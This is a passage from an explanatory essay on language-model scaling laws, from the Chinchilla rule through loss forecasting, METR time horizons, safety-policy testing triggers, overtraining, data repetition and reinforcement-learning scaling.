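| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Omitting the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's group had also fixed warmup, the opening stretch of a run in which the learning rate rises from near zero, at 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. On small budgets the best run would have ended before warmup did, so small models needed extra text to get past it. As budgets grew, the best amount of text then increased only slowly, so most of the extra compute went to parameters. The fixed batch of half a million tokens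 caused a similar problem by leaving small runs with only a few hundred updates.

The final set-up in the table used a constant learning rate, so decay can't be essential to the Chinchilla rule. Decay lowers the loss but barely changes the best model size. The two studies differ over how much the counting explains, partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues set out to explain 0.88 and needed the warmup to do it.

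All of these faults matter less as models grow. The embedding becomes a negligible share of the parameters, the first 3,000 updates become a small part of the run, and the loss depends less on exact settings. Kaplan's exponent therefore partly reflected how quickly the effects of these faults shrank with model size, which made it a poor guide to models a hundred times larger. It was also a failure of hyperparameter transfer, since the group had trained small models with settings suited to long runs of large ones. Porian and colleagues had a related weakness, because they tuned their settings only on runs of 20 tokens per parameter. This could have favoured that ratio, though a further analysis suggested that the effect was small.

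### How well the rule has held up

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up under more checks than the formula it came from. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper don't match the model designs it lists, with errors of up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 each time. But the figure depends on the tokenizer. According to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), the optimal number of bytes of text per parameter is nearly constant, so a developer whose tokens are longer should use fewer of them.

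The formula also assumes that the size and text penalties are independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large sets of runs and found errors of several percent where model size and text were far out of balance. Growing both together lowered the loss more than the formula allows. They fixed this by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

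loss = (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula, but the fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. On one set of runs, the old and new formulas gave token-to-parameter ratios that differed about tenfold at ten times the compute of the largest run. The direction of the change is less clear, because the best ratio fell with compute on one set of runs and rose on the other. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula was hardly more accurate than the old one.

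Even the fixed-budget method, the most widely used of the three, is biased, because the valley isn't exactly a parabola and experimenters don't always sample evenly around its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to data that Meta published for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It recommended about 60% too much text, but at that scale the error would waste only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million.

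### Purpose and uptake

Hoffmann and colleagues gave practical reasons for their work. A developer usually knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long, and wants to train the best possible model with them. They suspected that the race to build larger models was producing models that performed much worse than the available compute allowed, and they noted that a smaller model would also be cheaper to use. They measured bias and toxic language in the finished model, but did not present the study as safety research. They thanked Geoffrey Irving, among others, for comments. Irving was the safety researcher who had circulated the OpenAI memo on scaling language models at DeepMind. The 2022 study was therefore a capabilities project that corrected a rule developed by a group with several safety-motivated members.

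Judging by published models, other developers adopted the new rule in about a year. Google presented PaLM about a week after the Chinchilla paper appeared, too late for the paper to change PaLM's design. In 2023 the developers of PaLM 2, its successor, confirmed that parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate, and Google used the findings in planning its Gemini models. Porian and colleagues cite Meta's first two Llama models as part of the evidence that the new rule gives better results than Kaplan's. DeepSeek also found that parameters and text should grow roughly in proportion, with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the users of the fixed-budget method. They report that developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal split but deliberately train smaller ones on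 more text than is compute-optimal.

Pearce and Song blame the 2020 rule for wasting vast amounts of compute, which is fair if the comparison is with the correct rule, which DeepMind published 26 months later. But the 2020 rule also replaced an earlier habit of training small models on enormous amounts of text. RoBERTa-Large was trained on about 5,600 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and GPT-3 on 1.7. The Chinchilla target of about 20 tokens per parameter may not be right for RoBERTa, which learned by filling in missing words. Even so, developers who followed Kaplan may have gone from far too much text to too little and still ended up closer to the best balance of text and model size.

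## 2020 to 2026: the same curves in risk forecasts and training plans

A developer can use the Chinchilla formula to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and to predict the loss of a run before paying for it. People who worry about AI have used closely related curves to estimate when it might become dangerous and how often to test it. Both groups want to know about a model that nobody has trained yet. A predicted average loss is often enough to justify buying chips, but a risk assessor has to know whether the model will be able to do a particular harmful thing.

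### Forecasting a large run

To forecast a large run, a developer fits a power law with a floor to the final losses of a series of smaller models, all trained with the same recipe (the network design, the mix of text and the rules for scaling hyperparameters). The developer can test the fit by leaving out the largest model and predicting its loss from the others, which takes little compute. Poor settings are especially harmful on the smallest models, because they raise those models' losses, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large run too optimistic.

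A small error in the exponent also matters more the further a forecast extrapolates. Suppose the true exponent for the made-up family is −0.048 instead of −0.05. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the loss above the floor would be about 2% higher than forecast, and the developer would need about 1.5 times the compute to make up the difference.

OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training finished, OpenAI also registered a forecast for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Pass rates don't follow a simple power law, but OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate did, and extrapolated it from models with as little as a thousandth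 of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were good for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Extrapolation worked badly on another test, which required judging whether a past bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome. Models had become worse at this with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

According to the GPT-4 report, extensive tuning was not feasible at the model's size, so OpenAI needed to predict its performance reliably from small models. OpenAI also considered accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety.

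Ganguli and colleagues list several other ways developers use the curves. If a larger model fails to beat a smaller one, developers look for faults that appear only at scale, such as problems with numerical precision or data quality. They can also test whether a design change still helps in larger models, or work out that it helps as much as, say, making the model 10% larger, and then decide whether the change or the larger model is cheaper.

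A forecast can also be a reason not to build something. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict people's film ratings, from one to five. The largest model's typical error was 0.94, slightly better than the 0.98 from predicting each film's average rating, but specialised systems reached 0.82. If the trend continued, a language model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised systems.

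### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used compute trends to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, compared the compute needed to train such a system using 2020 methods with the compute a developer could afford in each later year:

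affordable compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra took reference points from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10⁴¹. Her estimates for training neural networks that run on about as much compute as a brain fell between these extremes, and she used the new scaling laws to make them.

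The scaling laws described text prediction, where a model gets feedback on every token, but feedback on a long project is rare. Cotra therefore multiplied some of her estimates by the amount of work a system must do before it can tell whether a change has helped. Nobody had measured this factor, and the values she used for it ranged over many orders of magnitude. Weighting all the possibilities, she put the median date at about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

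Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the brain's use of compute is a poor guide to how much the first successful algorithm will need. The lifetime figure now looks too low as a requirement, since Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute and nothing like an industrial revolution has followed from it. But Cotra never put much weight on that figure, and her method usefully let a critic change one input and see how far the date moved.

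### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

Developers brought scaling laws into their safety policies through effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better training methods. With a scaling exponent of −0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute reduces the gap between the loss and its floor by less than 7%.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute that triggers tests | Time to trigger at 5-fold growth a year | Time to trigger at 15-fold growth a year |
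| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, draft of December 2023 | 2-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 13 months | 8 months |

Epoch AI puts the growth of raw compute at the frontier at fivefold, and the last column includes an assumed further factor of three from better methods. The idea was to test often enough to catch a dangerous ability while it was still weak. This works only if the ability develops gradually between tests.

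Pre-training loss also doesn't capture what a model gains from post-training or better tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore paired their multiples of effective compute with a three-month interval to cover progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 version of its policy required a full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning progress.

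All three companies have since replaced these versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) centres on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules on their timing, redaction and external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

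### From loss to abilities

Ganguli and colleagues think a loss forecast predicts a model's abilities only on average, which makes testing more important. They compare the problem to weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Their examples include three-digit addition in GPT-3 and the performance of DeepMind's Gopher on the MMLU exam. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, while the full model scored 60%.

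They also had their models predict from a short description whether a defendant would commit another crime, a task they thought no one should give a language model. Accuracy rose with model size to 63%, close to the 66% of a commercial tool that American courts have used. The ratio of false alarms for Black defendants to those for white defendants also rose, reaching 2.2 when the description included race, compared with 1.9 for the tool. The developers had not trained the models for this task, and a loss curve would not have predicted these results.

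Some of the apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁴. Applied to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, this gives:

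| Model size | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 billion parameters | under 1% | under 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The values in the right-hand column rise much more steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92% of the sudden abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic mostly disappeared.

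This matters for forecasting because a smooth quantity can be extrapolated. OpenAI relied on this when it used log pass rates for HumanEval. But the safety problem remains, because a program that is 95% correct may not run, and someone trying to break into a computer needs the whole attack to work. A risk assessor would have to know in advance which smooth quantity to track and at what value the ability becomes useful.

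Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated scores to models with ten times more training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on a set of hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, took a different route and measured task length directly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In its usual form, the fitted curve is

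chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

where s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than a person would need. It also hides a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

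The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3 times a year at the earlier rate.

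METR was motivated by safety, and argued in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that forecasting capabilities matters for understanding and preparing for powerful AI. The paper plots time horizons against release dates, so it can track progress at companies that keep their compute secret. But the trend leaves out the causes of that progress, so it can't show what would happen if spending on compute slowed.

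Forecasters took up the measure quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used it to judge whether AI progress was speeding up. Eight-hour horizons had seemed possible by then, but the doubling time had shortened only from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the January forecast was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In November METR measured 27 hours, close to the January forecast, but this is a poor test of either forecast because METR had changed the tasks by then, and Cotra had doubted that anyone could build tasks able to measure the true horizon.

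### How far to trust the trend

The length of the horizon is much less certain than its rate of growth. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

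Equal steps on the plot may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a line through both stretches assumes that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty.

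*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models scored for much of 2025, and that the tasks' topics were public. A company that trained on similar problems, even by accident, could improve its models' results on the plot more than their general ability.

Most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, but METR's November tests included some that don't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than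 in Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a combined benchmark score, so the ratios partly reflect how that score was converted into a horizon, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, gaps this large make it unsafe to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do a day's ordinary work.

### Whether forecasting repaid the spillover

Defenders of the scaling laws can argue that early warning is very valuable when a field is small. The founders of Anthropic took the laws as a reason to expect powerful AI soon, Cotra gave funders a way to reason about dates, and the first safety policies used effective compute to schedule tests. A warning that brings people into safety research several years early could be worth more than most technical results. By the estimate in the debate under Conjecture's post, a month of faster capabilities does as much harm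 as a month of safety research does good. Forecasting would then offset a three-month speed-up if it was worth three months of the whole field's work, which is possible for a field as small as AI safety was in 2020.

Critics can reply that developers got much more out of the same curves. A developer needs little more than an accurate loss forecast to approve a budget, while a risk assessor still has to infer abilities from loss, and Cotra had to guess at that step. The warning that AI might advance quickly also depended little on the detail in Kaplan's paper, because Baidu's power laws and OpenAI's earlier measurements of fast-growing compute were enough to suggest it. The rule for dividing compute added little to the warning.

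*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) points out that more efficient training lets the largest spenders reach new abilities first and smaller developers reach them later. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The delay gives governments and large developers time to prepare defences, if the leaders find and report dangerous abilities. Forecasts of falling costs help them plan for that period, but the falling costs also bring those abilities within reach of more people.

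By 2026 companies were trying to warn about AI progress without revealing how to reproduce it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Naam called the redactions irresponsible, since outsiders can't check a conclusion without its evidence.

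Despite that drawback, OpenAI could have made this separation in 2020 by announcing that loss was falling predictably with compute while keeping the exponents and the rule for dividing a compute budget private. Safety researchers would have lost some precision in forecasts that were already uncertain by decades. Forecasting therefore offsets part of the spillover from the scaling laws, but it is a weak defence of publishing them in full.

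## 2023 to 2026: overtraining, scarce data and the cost of running models

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. A developer pays for training once, then pays to run the model for every token its users send or receive. Running costs grow with model size, so a developer with many users can save compute by training a smaller model on more text until it matches a larger one. Researchers call this overtraining.

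Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, were an early example. Meta justified them partly by their lower running costs, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024). It trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule recommends about 20. It trained the Llama 2 model of the same size on 2 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

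### Adding users to the budget

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training. If users run I tokens through the model over its lifetime, then

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × I

Sardana and colleagues, who worked at the software company Databricks, fixed the loss they wanted and searched for the model size and amount of text that reach it with the least total compute. The equations have no neat solution, so they solved them numerically. The condition for the best size still follows from the argument used for the Chinchilla formula. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% smaller. Every token becomes 1% cheaper, in training and in use. The size penalty rises by α% of itself, and the developer has to add enough training text to cancel the rise. The extra text increases only the training part of the bill, which is a fraction 3D ÷ (3D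 + I) of the total. The saving and the cost balance when

α × size penalty = β × text penalty × (1 + I ÷ 3D)

With no users, I is zero and this is the Chinchilla condition. As I grows, the best model has a larger size penalty and is trained on more text to make up for it.

The table uses the corrected Chinchilla constants from 2024 to compare three models with the same predicted loss, assuming users will run 1 trillion tokens through each.

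| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Running compute | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 203 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 5 billion | 510 billion | 102 | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 3 billion | 1.8 trillion | 590 | 3.2 × 10²² | 0.6 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²² |

The 5-billion-parameter model takes 26% more compute to train than the 10-billion one, but it uses less compute in total once users have run more than about 315 billion tokens. After a trillion tokens, it has used 21% less in total, and it is close to the best possible size for that demand. The 3-billion model is too small, because training it on the extra text it needs takes more compute than it saves in use.

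Sardana and colleagues' own examples, which use the constants printed in 2022, give similar savings. A developer who wants to match the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can train a 7-billion model and save 17% of the compute. To match the quality of a 30-billion model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

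Counting operations understates the cost of serving users. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend most of the time waiting for data from memory, so they may reach about 1% of their peak speed, against roughly 50% in training. If a developer ignores users when designing a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model that will serve 2 trillion tokens, only 1.3% of the compute is wasted, but the model costs 36% more than the cheapest one of equal quality. The calculation requires the developer to forecast demand before training starts. It also assumes that two models of equal quality attract equal use, although the smaller one answers faster and may attract more.

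### Predicting the loss of an overtrained model

Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted their formula almost entirely to runs with up to about 100 tokens per parameter, so nobody could be sure that it held far beyond that. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested it on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, and three collections of web text. They assumed that the exponents α and β were equal and rewrote the formula in terms of total training compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M. Since C is 6 × N × D and M is D ÷ N, the model size is the square root of C ÷ 6M and the amount of text is the square root of CM ÷ 6. Substituting these gives

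loss = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. For any fixed M, the part of the loss above the floor is a power law in compute, and the exponent is the same for every M. Overtraining therefore moves the line up on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope, and this is what they saw in their runs.

They fitted the formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss, and the small runs together used 300 times less compute than the large one. They also used the loss to predict the average error over 17 standard tests. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted average was off by between 0.05% and 3%, depending on the training text. Predictions for single tests were much worse, and those for HellaSwag were off by between 26%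 and 82%.

Later work has narrowed the range in which this formula can be trusted. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling even at 10,000, but more slowly than the formula predicts when it is fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. Extra text is therefore worth somewhat less than the table above implies, especially in its last row. The errors that Videau and colleagues found in unbalanced runs matter here too, because overtrained models are deliberately unbalanced. A developer can still fit the formula to overtrained models of the kind it plans to build, but it shouldn't extend a fit made near 20 tokens per parameter to 1,000.

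### Repeating text

Overtraining needs a lot of text, and the supply is limited. By the Chinchilla rule, a 530-billion-parameter model such as MT-NLG would need 11 trillion tokens, more than 30 terabytes of text. Most languages have far less than that. Developers can train on the same text in several full passes, called epochs.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how repeating training data affects a model's loss. They trained about 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, and compared runs that used equal compute but different amounts of unique text. Training for up to four epochs gave nearly the same loss as training on unique text throughout. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. Gains from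 further repetition shrank, and beyond about 16 epochs they nearly disappeared.

To include this in the Chinchilla formula, they replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number of effective tokens. With U unique tokens and R repetitions after the first pass,

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

Their fit gave R* ≈ 15. When R is small the formula gives almost full value to each repeated token, and however often a developer repeats the text, it is never worth more than 16 times the unique tokens. (They treated excess parameters in the same way, with a separate constant.)

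In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (October 2026), Chai and Xiong tested the formula more directly. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, then used the results to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. This gives the average value of a repeated token, where 1 means it was as good as a new one.

| Epochs | Value from the 2023 formula | Value measured by Chai and Xiong |
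| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.81 for a 59-million-parameter model, 0.59 for a 1-billion one (1 billion unique tokens) |
| 8 | 0.80 | about 0 at 5 training tokens per parameter, 0.65 at 300 |

In both studies, a second epoch is almost as useful as new text, but the 2023 formula overestimates the value of later epochs. This is consistent with the finding that four epochs barely raised the loss, because loss falls so slowly with more text that repeated tokens can lose a fifth of their value without much visible effect.

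The formula has a more basic fault, because it can't describe repetition that does harm. It always gives a repeated run at least the value of a single pass, yet about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that had a single-pass run to compare with finished with a higher loss than that run. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same thing in models trained for 44 epochs and knew that their formula missed it. Chai and Xiong instead added a penalty to the ordinary Chinchilla formula that grows with

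z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

This fitted all 175 runs in the main experiment with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-token version. It also explains why studies had seemed to disagree about whether repetition hurts large models more. If the unique text stays fixed, z rises with model size, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows with the model, z and the best number of epochs hardly change.

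The studies also differ on how to spend extra compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs somewhat faster than parameters. Chai and Xiong recommended increasing both at about the same rate until a repeated token is worth half a new one. That happens after four or five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. Beyond that point, adding either epochs or parameters raises the loss. Their largest models had 361 million parameters in the main experiment and 2 billion elsewhere, so applying these limits to a frontier model is a long extrapolation.

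Some techniques make repetition less harmful. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a training exercise that hid random tokens in the input, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one block of text several times before moving on to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats over the whole run.

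### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Gadre and colleagues left open whether the gains from overtraining survive post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where they did not. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its scores were about the same as those of the version saved at 1.5 trillion tokens.

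"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes this difficulty to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. In models of 15 to 90 million parameters trained for the paper, random weight changes of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so at some point the added damage outweighs what the model learned from the extra text. Smaller changes delay that point but also limit what the model can learn from fine-tuning.

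The learning rate seems to be part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models fine-tuned at a higher rate had lost more of their general ability. They trace the sensitivity to the decay of the learning rate late in pre-training, which lets a model settle where the loss rises steeply in some directions. This may partly explain the OLMo result, because the earlier versions were saved before the decay had finished. But Springer and colleagues decayed the rate to zero for each of their small models and still found that sensitivity rose with more text, so decay is probably not the whole explanation.

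The problem appeared in OLMo-1B at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter or more. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no sign of it at 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter, so it is unclear whether larger models avoid the problem or this one had not trained for long enough.

### What developers do now

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, July 2026) compares three open models with published training recipes. All three are mixture-of-experts models from Chinese developers, and all use the optimizer Muon for most of their weights. Apte counts training tokens per active parameter, because only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through, affect the compute for that token. The last column, added here, divides training tokens by all the parameters instead.

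| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | about 700 | 62 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 480 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion | about 650 | 20 |

Apte gives two reasons for the high ratios. The first is that adding experts lets a model store more without using more compute per token, which shifts the best split towards fewer active parameters and more text. The second is the cost of serving users. Apte thinks the first reason alone can't explain ratios this high, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 supports this, since it has no experts and an even higher ratio. When all parameters are counted, as in the last column, two of the three models are close to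 20 tokens per parameter, so a ratio of 650 doesn't mean thirty times too much text. The right figure for comparison with Chinchilla probably lies between the two columns.

### Reinforcement learning

The scaling laws described so far predict pre-training loss. Since 2024 developers have also devoted a lot of compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, often by writing out long reasoning first, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for this, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

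Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law. Their measure was the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C½ ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C½ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the share rises. With B = 1, using ten times C½ gives 91% of that gain. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it accurately predicted the results of the next 50,000.

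This forecast is useful but more limited than those from pre-training laws, because it extends a run that is already half finished, on problems like the ones in training. The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one set-up, changing the numerical precision of the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. In the same experiments, some recipes that looked better on a small budget ended up worse on a large one, so a developer has to fit the whole curve before choosing a recipe.

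Forecasts become less reliable on other kinds of problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one trained on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics and code, and then trained each with nearly twice the compute. The predictions held up well for mathematics and for average scores, but poorly for coding and planning. They also compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, a pattern that Meta reported for its model Muse Spark in April 2026. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the two laws were almost indistinguishable until the extra training. Then the mathematics-only model followed the straight line more closely, while the other flattened out. *An Empirical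 Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against laws that hold for arbitrary environments, because the best results in Craftax, a game used to test learning agents, did not follow one straight line throughout training.

### Longer reasoning at run time

A reasoning model can also do better by thinking for longer, which uses more compute each time someone runs it. Judging roughly from the charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3, raising the score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80% took 100 times more compute at run time, or about 10,000 times more training compute through reinforcement learning. These figures are rules of thumb for one kind of test, because they come from the slopes of a few charts, some with no numbers on the compute axis.

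Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it was a tiny part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. This led to a forecast in October 2025 that AI progress from added training compute would soon slow down. Judging by METR's time horizons, overall progress has not slowed since then. That trend also reflects better methods and data, so the slopes may still be right, but they were a poor basis for predicting overall progress.

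Longer reasoning also changes the inference-aware calculation, because every answer uses more tokens. If users ran 30 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion through the models in the first table, the 3-billion-parameter model would go from using the most total compute of the three to using the least, about a third as much as the 10-billion-parameter model. This assumes that models with equal pre-training loss reason equally well, which can't be inferred from the pre-training laws.

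## 2023 to 2026: Muon and optimizers derived from theory

μP tells a developer how to adjust an existing optimizer as a model gets wider. In 2023 three theorists restated it as a short condition on matrices, and a year later closely related mathematics led to a new optimizer called Muon. Developers have since used Muon to train several of the largest open models. The theory gives the form of Muon's update, but it explains Muon's speed much less well, and estimates of how much compute Muon saves vary widely.

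### The spectral condition

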